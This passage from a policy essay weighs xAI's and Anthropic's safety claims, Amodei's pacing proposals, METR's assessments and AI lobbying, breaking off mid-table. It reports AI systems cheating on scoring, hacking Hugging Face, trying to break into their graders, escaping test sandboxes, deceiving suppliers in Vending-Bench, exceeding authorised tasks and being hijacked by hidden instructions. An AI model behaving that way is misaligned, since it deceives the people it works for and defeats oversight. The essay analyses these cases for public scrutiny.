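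Suppose *p* is 20%, *q* is 12% and *s* is 25% (all invented). The left side is then 2 percentage points. If xAI's arrival led its competitors to cut their testing enough to add 3 points of risk, Musk would have done more good by staying out. If xAI is no more careful than the others, *p* − *q* is zero and the argument fails. A developer can also do some good without winning, by lobbying for better laws or showing competitors that a safeguard is affordable, but only if it is more careful than they are.

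### A late framework with two numbers

xAI was one of the companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It met that deadline with xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), which applied only to "future models not currently in development" and promised an updated policy within three months. A second draft, dated ten days later, repeated both points. xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, three months after even the later draft's deadline.

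In between, on 9 July 2025, it released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI had not published a report on safety tests with the launch, as other leading developers usually do. xAI claimed to have tested the model internally. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called the omission irresponsible and reckless. They worked for competitors, but they were right that outsiders had no way to check xAI's claim. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared six weeks after the model. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had also been late that spring, by about three weeks.

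The August framework set two numerical limits, more than some competitors offered. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. That test compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

The first limit suits the danger of misuse fairly well. xAI worked with biosecurity experts to pick out the steps where someone making a weapon would most need help, then built filters to block those topics. Even so, a persistent user can wear down a 5% limit. If each attempt succeeded independently, someone who asked 20 restricted questions would get at least one answer with probability

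1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer doesn't make a weapon, but an average rate says little about what a determined person could extract.

The second limit is hard to square with Musk's theory of safety. xAI thinks honesty will save humanity, yet it was prepared to release a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that about a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's reason was that people would use the model for programming, not as a general assistant. The post's deeper objection is that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That is mostly fair, since a model that lies when someone pushes it to is different from one that schemes for its own ends. But if the test measures the wrong thing, xAI had no limit for loss of control.

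xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the December version written to comply with California's SB 53, kept both numbers. xAI dropped them in June 2026 and now promises to proceed only if it judges a model's risks "acceptable" after considering all the evidence. Other parts of the new framework are stronger. xAI must evaluate its models before a public release, reassess its frontier models at least once a year, and plan its security against state-sponsored thieves as well as criminals. xAI also takes hacking more seriously. In December it considered its models less capable than a human professional and relied on training them to refuse, but in June it warned that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help.

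Outsiders caught xAI exceeding a published limit with Grok Code Fast 1, but without published limits they can't catch it doing so again. A vague framework is also harder to violate, which lowers xAI's risk of a penalty under SB 53.

### Grok's failures in public

| Date | What Grok did | xAI's response | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and began publishing them | Little |
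| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and gave other antisemitic answers | Apologised, and removed instructions that had encouraged Grok to offend | A Turkish court blocked some of its posts; Poland complained to the European Commission |
| November 2025 | Ranked Musk above famous athletes and thinkers | Musk blamed manipulative questions | Little |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Edited photographs to undress women and apparent minors | Limited image editing to paying users, then blocked such edits of real people | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok; Britain, the EU and California opened investigations |

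These incidents matter here because of how they happened, though none would count as a catastrophe under the state laws. In the first two, xAI released new instructions that affected millions of users without noticing what the instructions would do. In the last, it released an image tool whose misuse was easy to predict, and took about two weeks to restrict it properly after the abuse became widespread.

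xAI has described Grok's presence on X as an advantage for safety, because the public can see what the model does and the company can respond quickly. That works for an embarrassing answer, which xAI can delete. It is a bad way to discover that a model will help with a pathogen, for the reason Google DeepMind's researchers gave when they separated severe harms from the kind a company can fix as it goes along.

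Some of the failures were also failures of truth-seeking. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's truth-seeking Grok AI peddles conspiracy theories about Jewish control of* described Grok's antisemitic answers just before the launch of Grok 4 and Musk's plan from June 2025 to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and train later models on the result. Gary Marcus compared the plan to *1984*. After the launch, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, which is close to the opposite of the truth-seeking he prescribed in 2023. xAI changed Grok's instructions within days.

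The scandals did little harm to xAI's business with the government. The Pentagon announced its contract with xAI less than a week after the posts about Hitler. In January 2026, as investigations into the images of undressed people were starting, it said it would bring Grok onto its networks. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argued that the images were a governance failure for the federal agencies using Grok as well as for xAI, because they weakened confidence in how the government checks its suppliers.

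### What outside tests found

The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D for safety in July 2025. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI got a C. The institute published the letter Musk signed and has received millions of dollars from him, so the D is unlikely to reflect hostility toward him.

xAI now publishes much more about its models. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), released in April, it reported that the model complied with almost no harmful requests in ordinary chat, and with only 1% to 2% when users tried to trick it. The results were much worse when Grok acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. It went along with harmful tasks at a rate of 30%, and hidden instructions hijacked it in 33% of attempts. xAI deserves credit for printing these figures. They also show that it had concentrated on the conversations the public sees, while the industry was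 moving towards agents.

By September 2026, xAI was publishing under the name SpaceXAI. Its *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced an "entirely new safeguard stack" and called the model the strongest the company had tested at refusing dangerous requests and resisting tricks. In the company's own test, Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky cybersecurity requests.

Ten weeks later the security company Gray Swan published results that looked very different. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, while the best of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами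 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Both sets of figures can be right, because they measure different dangers. SpaceXAI tested whether Grok refuses to help bad people, which is a defence against misuse. Gray Swan tested whether Grok does what an honest user asked, which is closer to misalignment, the danger Musk talks about most. Cheating on a spreadsheet is much less serious than escaping human control, but the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a test. InternetUA also cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously.

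xAI has not been uniquely careless. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse, cheating in 62.8% of runs, though Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three models ran a simulated vending machine business for a year, and all of them deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. But Musk's argument requires xAI to be more careful than its competitors, and neither its paperwork nor its models' behaviour supports that.

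### Brussels, the states and Washington

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. It called the copyright chapter an over-reach and other parts of the EU's rules harmful to innovation. This is what someone who cared about catastrophe and little else would do. It is also what a company would do if it wanted to keep its training data private and had to show compliance with the AI Act somehow.

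xAI has sued over two state laws, neither of which deals with catastrophic risk. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets and force the company to speak. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law. The next month xAI sued Colorado over its law on discrimination by AI systems, which it said would make Grok repeat the state's views on contested subjects. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. xAI wrote a compliance framework for SB 53, which does deal with catastrophic risk.

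Musk had more access to power in early 2025 than any other AI executive has had. He had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump, and from January to May he led the administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, he had called for an independent "referee" to watch the leading AI companies and raise the alarm. Biden's executive order on AI was a small step in that direction. Trump revoked it on his first day, and Musk made no visible effort to get it replaced.

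Musk fell out with Trump that June over the budget bill that contained the moratorium on state AI laws. He attacked the bill for its cost, so the quarrel isn't evidence that he opposed the moratorium. The two men later made up, and in September 2025 the government agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency.

On federal bills, xAI has been much less specific than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its clearest commitments in Washington, the testing agreement with CAISI and the White House accord of September 2026, are both voluntary, so it is hard to tell whether Musk would accept an agency with the power to block Grok. He endorsed SB 1047 and backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, but xAI's own frameworks treat outside review as optional, which makes it a weak check. In the 2025 versions, the company said it "may" give unredacted information to outside testers or government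 agencies, as "necessities dictate".

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. He sued the company and Altman in February 2024, dropped the case in June, and filed a new one in federal court that August. He alleged that they had taken his money for a non-profit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, then turned it into a business. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that Musk, who sought $150 billion, lost the case in May 2026.

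The suit was connected to safety, because the non-profit's control was supposed to keep investors from overruling caution. People with no stake in xAI also objected to weakening that control. Musk's loss in court doesn't show whether he was sincere, and his conduct outside it is better evidence. In the spring of 2024, xAI quietly gave up its legal status as a benefit corporation, which had committed it to consider the public good as well as profit. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning a similar commitment. In February 2025, he led a group of investors, with xAI's backing, that offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's controlling stake in OpenAI.

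His companies' other cases against OpenAI do not concern safety. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring away an engineer. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case on 15 June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the theft, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). It was the second dismissal, and OpenAI asked for $1 million in legal fees (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026). Another suit accused Apple and OpenAI of shutting out competing chatbots. Musk's side settled with Apple in September 2026, and the judge would not let OpenAI see the terms (AppleInsider, *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI*, 2026).

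### Fear, rivalry and political bias

The simplest charitable reading is that Musk is sincerely afraid and runs a company that is bad at safety. His early warnings support the claim that he is afraid. In 2014 he had no AI company to promote and no AI rival to slow down, and he went on to put tens of millions of dollars into a non-profit. A ratio of about 3 to 1 in favour of sincere fear seems fair for that period. It is harder to believe that the company's poor safety record is an accident. xAI was new and in a hurry, which could excuse a thin report in 2024. But by the autumn of 2026, SpaceX was spending billions of dollars on AI equipment and could easily have afforded enough testers to discover that its model cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs.

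Rivalry probably explains much of how Musk has treated OpenAI, but rather little of what he believes about AI. The timing of the pause letter, the bid for OpenAI and the abandoned benefit status all fit the view that he uses fear of AI mainly to hurt competitors. That view doesn't explain why he gave warnings before he had competitors, or why his group reportedly sells computing power to Anthropic and Google, which helps two of xAI's strongest rivals. Someone trying to hold rivals back or slow the race wouldn't do that. His group looks more like a business selling spare capacity.

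A third possibility is that Musk and his critics mean different things by safety. In 2023 he presented truth-seeking AI as an answer to what he saw as ChatGPT's political bias. Since 2024 he has cited an answer in which Google's Gemini would not misgender a celebrity even to prevent a nuclear war, to argue that an AI with the wrong politics could kill people to advance them. xAI made the same complaint in its Colorado lawsuit, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes a test for "epistemic bias" alongside those for honesty and flattery. But xAI's framework calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative".

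This reading explains the most about xAI's conduct. The company has gone to court over what Grok may say and repeatedly rewritten its instructions after political embarrassments, but it said little about how Grok behaves as an agent until 2026. The reading is also compatible with sincere fear, since Musk seems to believe that bias and extinction are connected. That connection is weak, because an AI could hold no political opinions and still hide its mistakes, resist correction or cheat. In Gray Swan's test, Grok 4.7 cheated far more often than the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

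Musk's fear therefore seems real but has had little influence on xAI's policy. Without it, the company would probably still have rejected the EU's copyright chapter, sued California and Colorado, and sold Grok to the government. His endorsement of SB 1047 is the main exception. xAI could easily provide better evidence that it takes the danger seriously by restoring numerical limits to its framework and letting an outside body publish its findings on each new Grok before release. The referee Musk asked for in 2023 would have done much the same.

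## Slowing the growth of AI capabilities

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Under this approach, which he calls pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and protect each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Musk endorsed the slowdown in a three-word reply on X, "Dario is right", according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

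### What changed Amodei's mind

In January 2026, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable. By September, two developments had changed his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July also alarmed him. They attacked targets nobody had given them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

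He gave no calculation for that forecast. OpenAI has also pointed out, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking skills. But the controls meant to isolate the models also failed, and the forecast depends on those controls at least as much as on the models' behavior. Criticism from an Anthropic researcher also prompted Amodei's essay. Gibson reports that days before it appeared, the researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

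Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

- Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
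- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Of these measures, only embedded evaluation binds Anthropic now, and only because Anthropic promised to accept it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given METR, SecureBio and Accenture this kind of access by late November.

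### The second essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He asked Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally.

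Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes this figure from Reuters. Johnson reports that Amodei was open to two methods for the fifth element. The government could cap the computing power used for AI research, or it could stop companies from training and deploying new models until they had matching safeguards. He was more enthusiastic about the second, because a company could end its own pause by making its technology safer. He suggested that the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, could decide when a pause was justified.

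Amodei also wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's position is much more favorable to the states than Anthropic's October draft bill, which the company had by then promised to revise.

Anthropic took several steps without waiting for a law. Constantin reports that the company delayed pretraining its next models from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens who had already moved. As an experiment,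 when a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on future models.

### What the other companies did

Musk's companies have done little to act on those three words. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 in the same month, and the White House accord that xAI joined on 29 September contains no commitment to slow down. Hassabis backed the proposal's direction and Legg was open to it, but Constantin reports that Google DeepMind later credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities, on 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay.

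OpenAI has done more. According to Gibson, Altman told employees in September that the company was considering slowing development, and it had just delayed launching its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. Later that month it shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

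According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Altman and Brockman disclosed on 30 November that OpenAI had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The disclosure appeared in *People must remain in control of the future*, their essay proposing limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Those limits would restrict AI's level of capability, whereas Amodei wants to control how fast it improves.

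On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI trains models in environments with no internet connection, automatically halts the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These precautions directly address the Hugging Face attack, but they slow the growth of capabilities only when a model fails a test and OpenAI holds it back.

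### Whether capabilities are outrunning safety work

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, has produced the best outside evidence on Amodei's claim about speed. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they would not have been surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

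METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. So Amodei was probably right that AI had begun to speed up its own development, at least at Anthropic. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Either Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

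METR did not measure safety research, which AI might also be speeding up. If both had doubled, capabilities would not be gaining on safety, but other evidence suggests that they are. Anthropic stopped releasing models because its filters were not good enough for more capable ones. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped test environments in the summer of 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the main methods for checking alignment to get worse as models improve, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

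Outsiders also learned about the acceleration late. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic did not say it had met the threshold until November, so a legislature relying on its public reports would have been months behind.

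### Can anyone measure the speed?

In 2023, OpenAI's founders suggested a cap on yearly capability growth but didn't say how to measure it. Measuring it is still difficult. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single index, and scores on that index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. But METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. If a law capped progress at 1.5 times the historical rate, whether a company was found to have broken it could depend on which assumptions were used.

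Surveys of researchers are no better. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, six times the speedup METR estimated for the company's progress. METR (2026) had warned in May that a similar survey provided little evidence about risk.

Pachocki proposed a different measure on 22 November. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in text it hasn't seen. OpenAI publishes its logarithm:

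log-perplexity = −(sum of log *p* over all tokens) ÷ number of tokens

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while versions of GPT-6 scored below 0.8, according to 苏 (2026), in *OpenAI又想叫暂停*. At around 0.76, models began solving hard mathematical problems that OpenAI's researchers had thought about for years. Pachocki expects new abilities that he can't foresee between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a score they will not go below until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI.

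The measure doesn't depend on guessing which dangerous skill will appear next, but its scores aren't comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. In a made-up example, two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. If the first scores 0.80, the second scores 0.80 × 100 ÷ 130, or about 0.62, and appears to be far past the limit.

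Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix that, but not the problem that each company tests its models on its own private computer code. An outside evaluator could write a common test, keep it secret and run it inside every company, though nobody has yet proposed who would do this.

The Rupture Brief reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan raised a more basic objection on 4 December. Perplexity measures only pretraining, and companies now get large gains from a later stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same log-perplexity, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. A cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. He is probably right, but his argument also applies to Anthropic's six-week delay, which postpones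 pretraining but lets the company keep improving its existing models by other means.

A waiting period avoids most of these problems because an inspector needs only two dates: when the company finished training the model and when it first used the model for research. It also restrains self-improvement more as self-improvement speeds up. If each model is needed to build the next, then

generations per year = 365 ÷ (days of waiting + days to build the next model)

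Even if AI could build its successor instantly, the wait alone would limit the number of generations. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed that six more generations would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability, an assumption he considered optimistic. The last column uses his number.

| Wait after each model | Most generations in a year | Time gained over six generations |
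|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days (lower figure for the law) | 6 | 360 days |
| 90 days (upper figure for the law) | 4 | 540 days |

In September Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two". The wait he wants the law to require would come close to that, unlike the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted. Häggström called the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. It is more defensible as a trial of whether a company can apply such a rule at all, and Amodei said it might be lengthened.

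The rule has loopholes. A company could keep using the previous model, which may be almost as good, or dispute whether a new one "advances the frontier". It could also put off declaring that training had finished. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, proposed a stricter rule in June, under which the company with the best model could not use it for frontier research at all, while everyone else could. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, but he argued that a leading company that really wanted one would accept this rule, and that Anthropic was doing the reverse.

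### Would companies use the time well?

Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to learn how to prevent such behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from.

OpenAI's experience gives this some support. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which behaved badly, and then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. This is roughly what Amodei recommends, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from the extra time. Anthropic reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, but that doesn't show a slowdown was necessary to find them.

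Extra time helps less if a company spends it preparing to go faster. During a delay, it can buy more chips, test ideas on small models and then train a bigger model than it would have otherwise. The transfer of staff matters because some of Anthropic's most senior capabilities researchers are moving to safeguards, and they can't design the next model while they work there. The transfer will matter less if Anthropic soon moves them back.

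### Would rivals follow, and could they check?

Anthropic said in June 2026 that a slowdown would work only if the leading companies took part and had a credible way to show that they were doing so, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. METR's assessment was an early trial of this kind of verification. METR got more access than it expected, and it corrected the public record on a point that Anthropic had played down. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also did not request or get access to unreleased models.

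Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and it makes pacing difficult, because the best proof that a company has slowed down may also show its rivals how to speed up. Rivals would have to trust an evaluator's verdict without seeing the evidence. METR is in a good position to give one, because OpenAI also gives it access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, named METR as one of four embedded assessors, with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR, a small organisation, can therefore look inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, although each company decides what METR sees.

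OpenAI's embedded evaluators are also the best evidence for what Amodei calls the race to the top. He believes that when Anthropic adopts a good practice, recruits and customers ask for it elsewhere and competitors copy it. OpenAI copied this one within about two months. But hosting evaluators costs little compared with delaying a model, and a company that waits 60 days while its competitors don't will lose customers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's staying near the front also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

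China makes the problem harder. Six 60-day waits would take about a year, which is longer than the lead of "at least several months" that Anthropic claimed for American models in May. Chinese developers that learn by copying American models would also slow down, but by less than a year. Amodei relies on chip controls to protect the lead, and applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline could help the two governments handle an escaped model, but it can't show either of them how fast the other's developers are moving.

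### Who gains, and who decides

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, grants that Amodei believes what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he says was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. He also argues that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share sale. A slowdown can protect a leader by giving its customers less reason to switch and its investors more time to profit from the current model. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay. Investors therefore did not seem to expect a slowdown to cost the company much.

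How much the leader gains depends on how the rule is designed. Anthropic's wording applies the wait only to a model that advances the frontier, so a law with the same wording would hold back the leader while a close follower caught up. Amodei prefers a rule that blocks training until a company has adequate safeguards. That rule would instead favour whichever company has the best safeguards, and Anthropic probably expects to be that company. It would also reward the behaviour that makes AI safer, so his preference is weak evidence about his motives. Legislators should still not let the companies define "adequate".

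Karpf also objects that companies should not set their own pace. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, and Karpf replied that the government requires those supervisors and lets them impose heavy fines. Without government backing, he expects evaluators who earn a fraction of what the company's employees beside them earn to end up applying for jobs there, much as the auditor Arthur Andersen became too close to Enron. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it for its assessment, and OpenAI's rules for assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Those measures reduce the temptation but give the evaluators no authority. Amodei's second essay, published after Karpf's article, answers more of the objection by asking Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory.

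Legislation would also address the obstacle posed by competition law, under which good intentions are unlikely to excuse an agreement between rivals to hold back. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Supreme Court did not accept the danger of competition itself as a defence. Pachocki's common limits might face a similar challenge, because competitors would be agreeing not to build better products until some condition was met. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

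Competition law still allows each company to delay a model on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, and allows companies to lobby together for a law that slows all of them. OpenAI has promised concrete proposals for government action on the pace of AI development, including ways to monitor developers and change their incentives.

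## What spending, private lobbying and costly choices show about motives

OpenAI and its competitors lose almost nothing by promising proposals on the pace of AI. A company usually reveals more about its priorities when it spends money, makes a request it doesn't expect the public to see, or gives up business.

### Federal lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company.

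In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million on lobbying and Microsoft about $5 million, much the same as in earlier years. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises the Financial Times. Issue One found that Musk's social network X spent $190,000 in the first quarter, but that figure excludes his company SpaceX, which reports its lobbying separately.

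These totals are weak evidence of motives. Google's lobbyists also work on advertising and competition law, and a company that wants a strict law needs lobbyists as much as one that wants no law. Anthropic has outspent OpenAI while asking for tougher rules. In the second quarter its lobbyists concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). But it was also defending its business. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that its spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later, when it was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

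Lobbying matters more for who gets heard. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that the campaign group Public Citizen went through the disclosures for 2025 and found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI, overwhelmingly for corporate interests. Anthropic, however, lobbies for binding rules, and in the 2026 elections the groups that wanted more regulation outspent the ones that wanted less. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

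### The super PACs and the November elections

Two networks of super PACs dominated the AI industry's spending on Congress. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists neither Google nor Musk among the two networks' main donors.

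Meta set up its own committees for state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on them. Spending on state races fits Meta's interest in avoiding state laws. This money does not appear in trackers of federal spending.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for a New York City seat in the House. Before the Democratic primary in June, Public First spent about $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat him, according to Sataua. Their combined spending was about four times what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in six months. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher rejected both companies and promised to regulate them, according to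 Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

After that, the networks avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) matched federal spending records with independent race ratings in late October and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its autumn money into safe seats. Molly White, who tracks political spending by technology companies, has written that cryptocurrency super PACs also back candidates who are going to win anyway, which earns them goodwill and an impressive success rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts 74 wins for one crypto network in the 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, and 10 wins in 18 competitive races.

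| Group | Money behind it | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
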